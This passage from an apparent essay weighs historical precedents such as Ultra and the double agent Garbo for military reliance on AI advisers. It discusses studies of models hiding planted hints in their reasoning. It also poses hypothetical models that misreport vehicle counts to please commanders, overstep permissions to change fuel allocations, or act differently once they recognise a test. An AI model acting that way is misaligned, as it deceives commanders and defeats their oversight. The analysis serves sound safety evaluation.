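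Defenders can add that the older aids met different conditions. A general could question Stagg but not a dog. Nobody understood how aspirin worked, but doctors could see whether it relieved pain. Crews could not question the Mark 1, but they had tests and a list of its limits. Missing one condition therefore does not disqualify an AI system if something else serves the same purpose.

In each of those cases, people already had a substitute for an explanation, such as trials for aspirin or reconnaissance for Ultra. Suppose an army buys a program that nobody can explain, that nobody has tested on the kind of war it is fighting, and that produces targets faster than officers can check them. Its defenders can point to neither trials nor reconnaissance in place of an explanation. They would have to supply at least one of these before the comparison with aspirin or Ultra supported their case.

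## Is it new that nobody can say how the answer was reached?

Opponents of the argument from precedent say that even if an army has tested its program and has time to check the targets, it still lacks an explanation of the program's results. With Ultra and the gun computers, somebody could explain how a result had been reached. When a large neural network recommends one road over another, nobody on the commander's staff, at the contractor or at the company that trained the network can say why.

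Hardwig required a chain of reliance to end with someone who has the evidence. If nobody can say how an AI reached its answer, the chain does not end that way. But people once relied on aspirin when nobody could say how it worked, so this does not settle the question.

### How a network comes by its answers

A neural network turns its input into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model, the kind of network that produces text, may have billions of them. They start out random. In training, a program feeds the network a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the right word more likely. It shifts every weight a little in that direction, then repeats this with another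 passage. Developers later train the network further by rewarding the answers they want.

Nobody decides what a particular weight in a neural network is for. The engineer who cut the Mark 1's cam to follow the secant could explain its purpose. The Patriot's programmers meant to store 0.1 for a tenth of a second, but stored a slightly lower value, so anyone who found that number could see what it should have been. Someone who found the same number among a network's weights could not tell whether it was a mistake. The network's developers can repeat every multiplication that led to a recommendation and still not know whether the recommendation depended on the map, the reports or the wording of the question.

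### Opaque to the user, or to everyone

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, distinguished two kinds of opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if he does not know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowing its result. It is essentially opaque to him if his nature makes it impossible for him to know them all. The Mark 1 was opaque to most captains, but not essentially opaque, because any of them could have studied the manual.

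Humphreys thought that most computer simulations were essentially opaque, because their calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can reproduce or understand them in practice. He contrasted them with large research projects, such as the particle-physics experiment Hardwig described, which their members understand collectively.

He dated the change to the 1940s, so by his definition essential opacity is much older than today's AI. An officer who plans around a computer-generated weather forecast already depends on an essentially opaque process. Opponents therefore need an argument that goes beyond essential opacity. People chose the equations in a weather simulation and can defend them, so its opacity comes mainly from the amount of arithmetic. The amount of arithmetic in a neural network is at least as daunting, and nobody gave its individual numbers a meaning.

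Whether current models are essentially opaque depends on which elements count as relevant, and Humphreys held that this varies with the kind of process. If every multiplication counts, the models are essentially opaque, because no human could follow them all. But a commander wants to know only which facts the recommendation rested on, and whether it would have been different if one of them had changed. Nobody has shown that people can never find this out about a neural network. Humphreys allowed that new mathematics could remove a simulation's opacity, and San Pedro argued in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. Most of the workings of current models are opaque to everyone, including their makers, but how much of that opacity is permanent is an open question.

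### Officers who cannot explain themselves

A contributor to the blog Crooked Timber (2026) pointed out that many processes in our brains are inaccessible to us, although we can track what goes in and what comes out. On the strict reading of essential opacity, a general is therefore as opaque as a neural network.

Suppose a veteran officer halts his company outside a village because something about it bothers him. When his colonel asks why, he says there is no washing on the lines. That may be what he noticed, or he may have thought of it after he halted, and he may not know which. His answer is useful either way, because anyone with binoculars can look at the lines, and someone who knows the village can say whether they are usually full at that hour. If they are, the empty lines are a good reason to halt, even if they aren't why he did.

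The officer's colleagues also know roughly how he came by his instinct, because he developed it on patrols like their own. They can guess what set it off, and that it will be less reliable in his first week in a jungle. Soldiers have much less to go on with a network that has learned to tell tanks from cars by which camera took the picture, because no soldier would make that mistake and so none would think to look for it.

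Stagg kept consulting the Admiralty's forecasters before D-Day without ever learning the basis of their five-day forecasts, which makes them a harder case for opponents. But he did not have to take such forecasts on trust, because Robinson had scored them. If a forecaster's instinct had been good, the scores would have shown it even if he could not explain it.

It is therefore not new for an adviser to be unable to say fully how he reached his view. Whether a model's opacity is equivalent to an adviser's is still an open question, and it matters to Zerilli and colleagues' dispute with Günther and Kasirzadeh over double standards. The answer depends largely on what an adviser's stated reasons are good for, and whether the reasons a model produces are good for the same things.

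### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and a commander could read it much as he would read a staff paper. Researchers call this text faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, some of them graduate-level science, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. A typical hint in tests of this sort is a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. The worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 39.7% of its influenced runs, and the best did so in 89.9%. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

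These percentages depend on how the researcher decides what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The test also covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, the failure to acknowledge an influence that the researcher planted.

The multiple-choice result matters to a commander who wants independent confirmation. Suppose an intelligence officer has written in the file that the enemy will come from the east. A model reads the file, answers "east", and supports this with a paragraph about roads and fuel. The paragraph may be sound, but if the officer's opinion tipped the answer and the paragraph does not mention it, the commander will mistake the model's answer for independent support. Young found that hints which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people had one of the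 lowest rates of acknowledgement, 53.9%. He also cited Cornish and Rogers, who tested one model on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

What the commander sees also depends on what his software displays. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young took this to suggest that models recognise the hint and suppress the admission. The gap may also partly reflect that answers are shorter than reasoning. In either case, software that displays only the answer would hide most of the acknowledgements.

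Even when the stated reasoning is honest, a reader may not be able to tell which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by cutting off a model's reasoning after each step and letting the model finish from there 50 times. A step mattered if the model reached its original answer much more often when it continued from after that step than from before it. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost the same because the model seemed to be checking itself for an error in both. One made no difference, while the other, which uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point, raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to about 94%.

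The researchers then asked other language models to read the text and pick out the steps that mattered. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best possible score. A model the researchers trained for the task came close to that score when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but did poorly when it ended in a right one.

The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, mostly with the models' extended reasoning switched off, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems or to military questions. On the harder problems, the reasoning almost always included at least one step that mattered, but on easy ones it often included none. That is mildly reassuring, because a commander would presumably want to read the reasoning on hard questions.

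Ministers who read Lindemann's paper on bombing had an advantage over readers of an AI model's reasoning, because anyone could see that halving the number of bombers would halve the tonnage. A model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer, so its readers cannot know which assumption to challenge.

### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability research tries to look past a model's stated reasons and find out what is happening inside the network. One of the more detailed attempts is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand sample texts, made the model more likely to produce that word later. They could then list the words whose patterns were strongest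 at any moment in the model's processing.

Researchers have often found steps inside language models that appear nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes giving one of the company's Claude models the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" showed up inside the model, which then answered 8. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. They had found an intermediate step and shown that the answer depended on it, which is close to what a commander means by asking for a reason.

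The readable patterns made up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity but strongly influenced what it reported. In one experiment, the researchers split the model's internal representation of a concept into a readable part, about 6 or 7% of it, and the rest. When they swapped the readable part for that of another concept, the new concept rose into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

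Another experiment bears on the veteran officer's intuition. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so its report about the language no longer matched the language it was using. A person who speaks grammatically without thinking about grammar might likewise give a wrong account of the rules he follows.

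Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model Anthropic did not make, which matters because Anthropic was studying its own products. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their method covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, that some of the lists made no sense to them, and that they do not know how to predict whether a given task will use the readable part at all. The method also lists words without showing how they are related. If "bridge", "enemy" and "north" appeared while a model was choosing a road, an analyst would not know whether they meant that the enemy held the northern bridge or had blown it up.

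In these results, researchers learned why a network gave its answers to a few simple questions. That is still far from a full account of how a network reached a recommendation drawn from hundreds of reports.

### Holding an adviser to his reasons

An officer who gives a reason commits himself to it, and it hardly matters whether that reason was what first led him to his view. If he tells his general that he prefers the northern road because the southern bridge cannot carry tanks, and engineers then strengthen the bridge, the general will expect him to reconsider. If he still insists on the north, he has to give a better reason or look foolish. His colleagues remember what he said, and knowing this makes him more careful the next time.

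When a model is asked why it made a recommendation, it produces more text, but nothing ensures that this text describes what led to the recommendation or that the model will behave consistently with it later. In a related experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked a model to choose between outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its response, committing it to the option it had rejected, and let it continue. In 88% of cases it argued for that option, even though the word "BUT" was prominent in the internal activity the researchers could read. When they made it begin with a factual error or a plainly wrong account of someone else's preference, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

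When Eisenhower invited Stagg to be more optimistic, Stagg said no. Comparing him to a model is not entirely fair, because nobody could start Stagg's sentences for him, and a commander who only asks a model a question isn't starting its sentences either. But a staff officer who has a model finish his half-written estimate is doing something close to that, and the choice between two defensible plans is more like the choice about food prices than like a question of fact.

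One advantage of models over officers is that people can ask them the same question again under controlled conditions. *Position* (2026), a call for developers to train language models to be self-consistent, includes a test that does this with a modified question. Testers rewrite the question to change the factors the model gave as decisive in its reasoning. The reasoning is faithful if the model's behaviour on both versions matches what the reasoning implied.

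Suppose a model recommends the northern road in 45 runs out of 50 and gives the weak southern bridge as its reason. The staff change one line of the file so that the bridge can carry tanks, run the model 50 more times, and still get the northern road in 43. The bridge's weakness can hardly have decided the recommendation. The staff could not test an officer this way, because he would remember his earlier answers. Developers could also use the test in training, and a model that learned to pass it would be more like the officer who feels bound by what he has said.

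A record of the model and its exact input would also partly address Boothby's worry that nobody may be able to find out why an AI went wrong. Investigators might at least be able to reproduce the error and see which changes to the input made it disappear, whereas the officer who misplaced the Chinese embassy could only describe what he had done.

All this takes time, and commanders need it most for advice that is hardest to check in other ways. Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College study *Fighting with Data*, pointed out that if a program identifies a tank, an operator can look at the sensor data himself. Nobody can know in advance whether a proposed plan will work. Even the result may not settle whether the advice was good, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a chance pattern in the data. Pfaff thought that users then judge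 the output almost entirely by how well it fits their own experience, which can reinforce their biases, and a fluent explanation would make that easier.

### Could the people in between fill the gap?

Nobody at a headquarters is likely to run a hundred versions of a question unless it is somebody's job. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) gives the name "integrators" to the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and mediate between its developers and the officials and officers who use it. Developers often know little about military affairs and users often know little about the technology, so integrators have to understand both. The paper is about decisions on whether to go to war, but an army that uses AI to plan a battle would need such people too. The Ultra representatives did much the same work between Bletchley and the generals.

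A representative could consult people at Hut 3 who knew how each signal had been produced. An integrator who asks a network's developers why it recommended the northern road will learn no more than the commander did. But he can find out what data they trained it on, how they tested it, and whether an update has changed its behaviour since last month. He can also check whether it tends to repeat opinions it finds in the file, and run the test with the altered bridge. He could then advise on when to distrust the network, as an experienced sailor could with the Mark 1, but he couldn't explain why, as an engineer could.

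Müller and colleagues doubted that integrators would always have the standing to do this. Their good work goes unnoticed, and people tend to blame failures on the design or the user. Some may be outside consultants whom a powerful user can dismiss, and people in a weak position are inclined to keep quiet about problems. The Ultra representatives had less of this problem because they were only on loan to the command. Müller and colleagues wanted armed forces to treat integration as a complex, safety-critical role rather than a junior technical job, with compulsory training and regular discussions with users.

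They also saw that integrators would have trouble learning from experience. An army knows what it wants from a cipher, and the cipher has failed if the enemy reads the messages, but a government that goes to war on a model's advice will never see what would have happened if it had not gone to war. Integrators also have only a handful of senior users, who change with each term of office, so they cannot compare two versions of a system on large groups as a software company would.

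Users may not welcome what an integrator learns about how a system reaches its answers. Müller and colleagues cited a 2003 American military planning system whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer, more complicated method it offered. An integrator whose general wants one recommendation and one reason will be tempted to supply them, even if his own tests have shown that changing the reason does not change the recommendation.

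## Is it new that the adviser may have aims of its own?

An integrator who tests a model's reasons is mostly looking for mistakes, but he may also have to check whether the model is pursuing a goal its makers never intended. Nobody had to check the Mark 1 fire-control computer for this. It could be badly adjusted, or its crew could use it beyond its limits, but it would not aim the guns accurately in drills and then aim them wide because the target was a particular ship.

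Staff officers have aims of their own, and commanders know roughly what to look for. An officer may want promotion, or to please his chief, as some people suspected of Willoughby. Opponents of the argument from precedent say a trained model is harder to judge, because it may have something like an aim that nobody chose or has identified.

Training could give a model aims of its own by accident. Suppose an army trains a model to report how many of a brigade's vehicles are fit to fight, and rewards it whenever the brigade commander accepts the report without question. The model can earn the reward by counting accurately or by reporting numbers that commanders like to see. While most of the vehicles are in good repair, both habits produce nearly the same reports, so the trainers can't tell which one they have taught. But if half the vehicles have broken down and the commander badly wants to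 attack, a model that has learned the second habit would give him a wrong number when he most needs an accurate one.

German intelligence relied for years on a source that served it well until the decisive moment. Unlike the model, this source was run by people who chose that moment.

### How the British built up Garbo

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, offered to spy for the British in 1941, and they rebuffed him three times. According to *Agent GARBO*, an account by MI5, he then got himself hired by German intelligence in Madrid by posing as a pro-Nazi official on his way to London. He went to Lisbon and made up his reports from a guidebook and library books. In one he claimed that there were men in Glasgow who would "do anything for a litre of wine".

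In April 1942, according to HistoryNet, the codebreakers at Bletchley read a German signal that passed on Pujol's report of a convoy leaving Liverpool for Malta. No such convoy existed, but the Germans believed the report and soon ordered units to intercept the ships. The British brought Pujol to London that month and gave him the code name Garbo. With his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, he invented 27 sub-agents, including a Welsh nationalist who led a band of fascists in Swansea. The two men wrote the Germans 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each.

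Garbo belonged to the Double-Cross System, through which the British ran German spies as their own. Masterman (1972), the historian who chaired its managing committee, wrote in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* that "a long period of truthful reporting" usually had to come before the lie. His committee met every week to decide which facts its agents could give away, weighing the trust each fact might win against the harm it might do. Masterman thought the British had established many agents without revealing anything especially secret.

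A letter about the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942 shows how MI5 limited the harm of giving the Germans true information. In it, one of Garbo's imaginary agents reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was accurate and postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed the letter to arrive too late to be of use. The Germans replied to Garbo that they were sorry about the delay and that his last reports had been "magnificent".

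### The message of 9 June

By 1944 the Allies wanted the Germans to expect the main invasion in the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest to England. They invented much of an army group, supposedly based in south-east England under General Patton. Masterman's agents reported its units to the Germans piece by piece, along with real ones.

Garbo was to warn Madrid in the early hours of 6 June that the invasion force was leaving, too late for the Germans to do much about it. The German operator was not on the air at the agreed time. Garbo complained bitterly about the Germans' negligence, and the episode further improved his reputation.

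Just after midnight on 9 June he began a two-hour transmission. He claimed that the Allies had had 75 divisions in Britain on D-Day, when they had about 50. He also pointed out that none of Patton's formations was fighting in Normandy, which was true because many of them did not exist. According to The Local, he called the landing a "large scale diversionary operation". He said the real attack would come at the Pas de Calais.

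Two days later Berlin told Madrid that all Garbo's reports of the past week "have been confirmed without exception". The Germans had confirmed only the parts they could check, which did not yet include his claim about Calais. On 29 July they told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross, and Britain made him an MBE that December.

Historians disagree about how much the message changed. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* (2026), an extract from a book by a National Archives specialist, says the high command had authorised an armoured division and other forces to move to Normandy on 8 June, but halted them after the message reached Hitler. Masterman reported that about seven German divisions stayed near Calais for a fortnight when the Allies had expected them to go to Normandy. He refused to say how much of this was due to the agents, because the Allies were also using fake radio traffic and dummy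 landing craft.

Another HistoryNet article, citing a book by Mary Kathryn Barbier, casts doubt on the familiar story that Garbo held a German army at Calais. The historian David Kenyon has warned that a report that convinced the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, did not necessarily convince the high command. But Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports, according to FAS's *Fortitude South*. The message clearly reached the top and was believed there. It is harder to show that the orders would have been different without it, because Hitler had long thought Calais the most likely place for a landing.

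### Why the Germans could not check him

Masterman listed six ways the Germans could learn about Britain: aerial reconnaissance, intercepted radio, prisoners, older knowledge checked against the newspapers, neutral embassies, and agents. After France fell in 1940, the British came to control the agents. The Germans could not fly enough reconnaissance over southern England to count divisions, and the radio traffic they intercepted included signals from units that did not exist. The same planners had arranged the agents' reports and the false signals, so an analyst in Berlin who found that they agreed would have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

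The Germans captured men in Normandy from divisions that Garbo and the other agents had already named, and each capture confirmed another report. Masterman thought this made the Germans more inclined to believe what the same agents said about the troops still in England. The prisoners were independent of the British planners, but they could confirm only the true part of what the agents reported.

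The officers who handled Garbo also had aims of their own. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, a researcher's study of wartime wireless, quotes several histories that describe Abwehr men abroad who needed a supply of reports to justify their comfortable posts. By one account, Admiral Canaris, the head of the Abwehr, said he did not care whether the British controlled every German agent in Britain, as long as he could say he had agents there.

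The British were bad at finding Garbo's transmitter. When they tested their own detection service in the spring of 1944, without telling it where the transmitter was, he was on the air for 29 hours in a month before the vans even began to look. Historians often treat his ability to transmit for two hours without being found as the clue the Germans missed. A German officer who suspected Garbo for that reason would have been right, but only because he overestimated the vans.

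A single odd fact would not have shaken the Germans' confidence. HistoryNet describes a British plan to expose one of Britain's own double agents through obvious blunders, so that the Germans would think the British clumsy and trust the other agents more. However hard the British tried, the Germans went on believing in him. When agents warned of invasions of Norway that never came, the Abwehr assumed that the agents had been honestly misled or that the Allies had changed their minds.

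### How the British knew he was believed

The British could watch both ends of the deception, because they decided what Garbo sent and Bletchley read many of the messages in which the Abwehr passed it on and discussed it. The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* reproduces one that carried his claim about Calais to the German high command. Masterman's staff also studied the questions the Germans asked and how much they paid, which he thought a rough but very good test of an agent's standing. A German map of May 1944, later captured in Italy, showed the imaginary army in place.

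This view was incomplete. Hamburg sent the reports of another agent, Tate, to Berlin over a telephone line, so the British could not intercept them and for a time doubted that the Germans still trusted him.

They were also relying on people with motives of their own. Lily Sergueiev, an agent codenamed Treasure, had a secret signal she could put in her messages to tell the Germans she was under British control. She hid this from MI5 for a time, apparently out of anger over the death of her dog. Every message she sent during that time may have been just what her controllers wanted, but they did not know she could betray them whenever she chose. MI5 dismissed her soon after D-Day.

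### What a good record can prove

German officers judged Garbo by how often he had been right. This told them almost nothing about the possibility that worried them least, that the enemy controlled him. An invented case shows why. Suppose an officer puts the chance that the enemy controls an agent at 10%. An honest agent, working alone, gets nine reports in ten right. A controlled agent can get every report right, because the people running him know the truth and want him believed. An honest agent would get twenty reports in a row right only about 12% of the time. After twenty correct reports, Bayes's rule raises the chance that the enemy controls the agent from 10% to about 48%.

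If honest agents were right 99 times in 100, the same run would raise the figure only to about 12%. The officer would have no reason to lower it in either case. A run of correct reports helps him tell a careful agent from a careless one, but an agent who is waiting for the right moment to deceive him will also be careful.

The officer could have asked how much the Allies would have lost by letting him have each report. A letter that arrived after the landings in North Africa did them no harm, and a warning a few hours before D-Day did them very little. If Garbo had given away a convoy in time for submarines to sink it, that would have been much better evidence of his loyalty, since Allied controllers would hardly have sacrificed so much. The Germans counted his accurate reports without asking whether they could have acted on them.

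A good record therefore supports trust only if the source would behave the same way when the stakes change. Ultra met this condition as long as the Germans did not know anyone was reading their messages, because they had no reason to word an important order differently from a trivial one. After Rommel's surprise attack in 1941, the British briefly feared that the Germans had found out. Garbo never met the condition, because his controllers had built his record in order to use it once.

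An army that tests a model on routine tasks and then trusts it with a decisive one assumes that the model will behave the same way in both. Robinson's scores for the D-Day forecasters came from easier weather than they later faced, but the weather did not depend on what Eisenhower hoped to hear, whereas the vehicle-counting model's errors would depend on what its commander hoped to hear. A tester could check for this by giving the model the same list of broken vehicles twice, once for a routine return and once just before an attack that the commander plainly wants. If the count is higher before the attack, he should stop relying on the model, whatever its average accuracy. The test works only if the model does not recognise it as a test.

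### What experiments on language models show

Young's models came close to concealment, because they usually left a planted hint out of their final answers. An intelligence officer who left out a colleague's opinion in the same way would be hiding his source. The model in Anthropic's test argued for an option it had rejected, but it had not set out to mislead anyone, because researchers had written its opening words.

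Both experiments used general language models that answered questions in text. The models had no orders to exceed or equipment to misuse, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would overstep its authority. Armies have long had to deal with people who do, which is why the 1940 manual covered orders that a staff issued without the commander's knowledge.

Suppose a planning model is allowed to read the fuel allocations but not change them, and it changes them anyway to make its proposed route possible. It might have taken its task too literally, or its training might have rewarded finished plans so strongly that it treats every limit as an obstacle. The unit loses its fuel either way, but the army should care about the cause. It can correct a misread instruction by rewording it, while a habit of working round limits would turn up again in tasks that nobody had thought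 to check.

### Can software have aims?

Pujol could have explained why he deceived the Germans, but a neural network multiplies numbers, and some people think it is a mistake to speak of its aims. Definitions of AI do not settle whether it has any. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition in which systems work to "human-defined objectives", which leaves the aims with people. They also object to a standard textbook's account of AI as the building of agents that do the right thing, because a toaster does the right thing when it toasts bread properly.

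Talk of aims is justified when it predicts how behaviour will change with circumstances. Saying that a homing torpedo is trying to hit a ship predicts that it will turn when the ship turns. Saying that a toaster aims to make toast adds nothing, because a toaster does not look for another way to toast a slice too thick for its slot. By this standard the vehicle-counting model aims to have its reports accepted, because saying so predicts when its errors will grow. This requires no view about whether the model has experiences or intentions. Unlike the torpedo's designers, who know what it is trying to do, the model's trainers would be surprised by its aim.

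The objectors are right that words can suggest a person who is not there. The Germans gained respect for one of Garbo's sub-agents, a daring young Venezuelan, after reading about his secret trip to the Isle of Wight, but MI5 had invented both the man and the trip. A model that writes like a dutiful staff officer is no more likely to behave like one than a model that writes curtly. Calling a model's errors lies may also lead a commander to look for malice when he should ask what the developers rewarded it for.

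### Systems too narrow to have any

Many military systems leave little room for any of this. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should say which system they mean. Their survey covers systems ranging from image recognition to swarms of munitions and routine office software. A program that labels a picture as showing a tank or a tractor does not try to please a general and cannot build up trust to exploit later. Unless its makers alter it, it will normally give the same picture the same label just before an invasion as on any other day. It can still be badly wrong, but its errors are more like the Mark 1's faults than Garbo's deceptions.

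Wood and colleagues describe several narrow systems, including the face-recognition system of Clearview AI, a company that has offered its services to Ukraine. They question whether the system is reliable and whether the company could lawfully collect the photographs. An army that worried about the system's hidden aims would be neglecting these real problems.

But armies often combine narrow programs with broader ones. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform sold by the American company Palantir that brings together data from satellites, radars and social media. Some of its models pick out vehicles in images and others search text. Palantir says users can also ask it questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it, so the platform may not perform as well as reported.

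In a system built like this, the general may never see the image program's label for the picture. He asks how many tanks are near the river, and another program writes him a sentence. If that program is a language model, its training may have taught it to give answers that people find satisfying. Even thorough tests of the image program would not show the army how the sentence would change if the general had already made clear that he meant to cross the river.

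## Which of the old checks still work when the adviser is an AI?

A general who wants to know how many tanks are near the river can still send an aircraft to look, as headquarters did at Essay. The share of his software's answers he can check this way depends on how many it gives in a day. The value of the check also depends on whether the aircraft's pictures reach him directly or through the same software.

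### What AI does in a command post

The American armed forces now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the Pentagon. It combines drone video, satellite pictures, maps and intelligence reports. According to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, its models identify objects and give potential targets a confidence score. Once a target is confirmed, the system suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a person gives the final approval.

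About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026. By September the number had passed 100,000, according to a senior official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of the growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February. The Pentagon credits Maven with helping its forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Officers also use Maven for ordinary staff work. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps, which opened Maven to all its commands in October, has moved its situation reports into a Maven application. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, a tool inside Maven gives the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds. An official there said four to five people used to spend hours on this. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom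 built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the claim.

On 9 March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Department policy still requires people to select every target. DefenseScoop also reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the forces fighting Iran, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

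It is harder to establish which company's language model Maven uses. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reported that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while NDTV described Anthropic's Claude as central to the system. Commanders need to know which report is right, because the track record of one company's model is a poor guide to how another's will perform.

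### When two models agree

Asking another AI model is quick and cheap, so it is tempting to treat its agreement as independent confirmation.

Suppose two advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Both will be wrong on the same question 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 10% of the time if they share every error, in which case the commander gains nothing by asking the second. Most pairs of advisers fall in between. The chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their errors (0 if independent, 1 if always shared).

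| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | Share of the first adviser's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 72% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 8.3% | 21% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | None |

The middle rows use realistic figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations measure how far each forecast missed, not whether a yes-or-no answer was wrong, so the table is only a rough guide. If each adviser alone is wrong 10% of the time, these figures imply that two people who agree are wrong about 3% of the time, and two models that agree about 8%.

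*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in exam questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong answers. In another set, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

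Models from the same company shared more errors, so an army could choose its second model from a different company. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the official answers, since two good models would give the same answer and both be marked wrong. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between them, so a buyer could easily have taken them for independent advisers.

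Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took the majority answer. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a lawyer who did not already know the answer could not have told which model was right.

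None of these experiments used military questions, and newer models have since overtaken the ones in the forecasting study. Officers who went to the same staff college also share errors. The results are still a good reason not to treat a second model's agreement as confirmation equivalent to a reconnaissance photograph.

Using photographs as a check is slow, and critics cited in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) feared that people would not have enough time for it. The figures from Iran do not quite prove them right. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days means about 340 a day, and 22 officers working eight-hour shifts could check that many against a separate source if each check took half an hour. But Maven's best-known success is reducing the number of people needed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports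 that it allowed the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A headquarters that kept only those 20 would have nobody to spare for checking, even if the pace of the war allowed it.

### Copying the artillery

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) proposed extending to AI the artillery's rule of computing firing data twice. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer who oversees fires at its cyber command.

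Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to recommend plans that are excellent but make no sense to the commander. Their example is General Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in which he marched deep into enemy territory and left his supply line behind. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless but obeyed because he knew and trusted Grant, and the plan worked. An officer cannot know an AI system in that way. Hill and Blair doubt that explanations would help, because a system can produce a comforting account that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

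Hill and Blair would have several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. If the answers agree closely enough, the recommendation goes to the commander. If they disagree, people look for the cause, which might be bad data or a hidden bias. Hill and Blair compare this investigation to adjusting artillery fire after the first rounds miss.

Checking one AI system against another works best when they make different errors. Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data, but they do not say how an army would find out whether this had worked. It would have to give the systems the same problems with known answers and count how often they failed together. If their errors had a correlation of 0.77, the second system would expose only about a fifth of the first one's mistakes. The check would still be useful, because when two systems give different answers to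 a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong.

The comparison with adjusting fire has another flaw. The observer sees where the shell landed, so he can check the gunners' calculation against the ground. Comparing two AI systems that disagree provides no such check, because they could move towards agreement and both still be badly wrong.

Plans are also harder to compare than firing data. Two gun crews can require their bearings to match within a few mils, but no such tolerance exists for two plans to take a city. If one system recommends Grant's march and two recommend a safer approach, a human officer has to decide whether the odd one out is brilliant or mistaken. Hill and Blair set out to solve this problem. If all three recommend the march, the commander has more reason to take it seriously, but how much more depends on how often those three have been wrong together.

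The proposal suits narrower tasks better. A conventional route-planning program and a language model could both calculate how much fuel a division needs to reach the river. They would probably make different kinds of mistakes, and staff could compare their answers in litres.

### Problems with known answers

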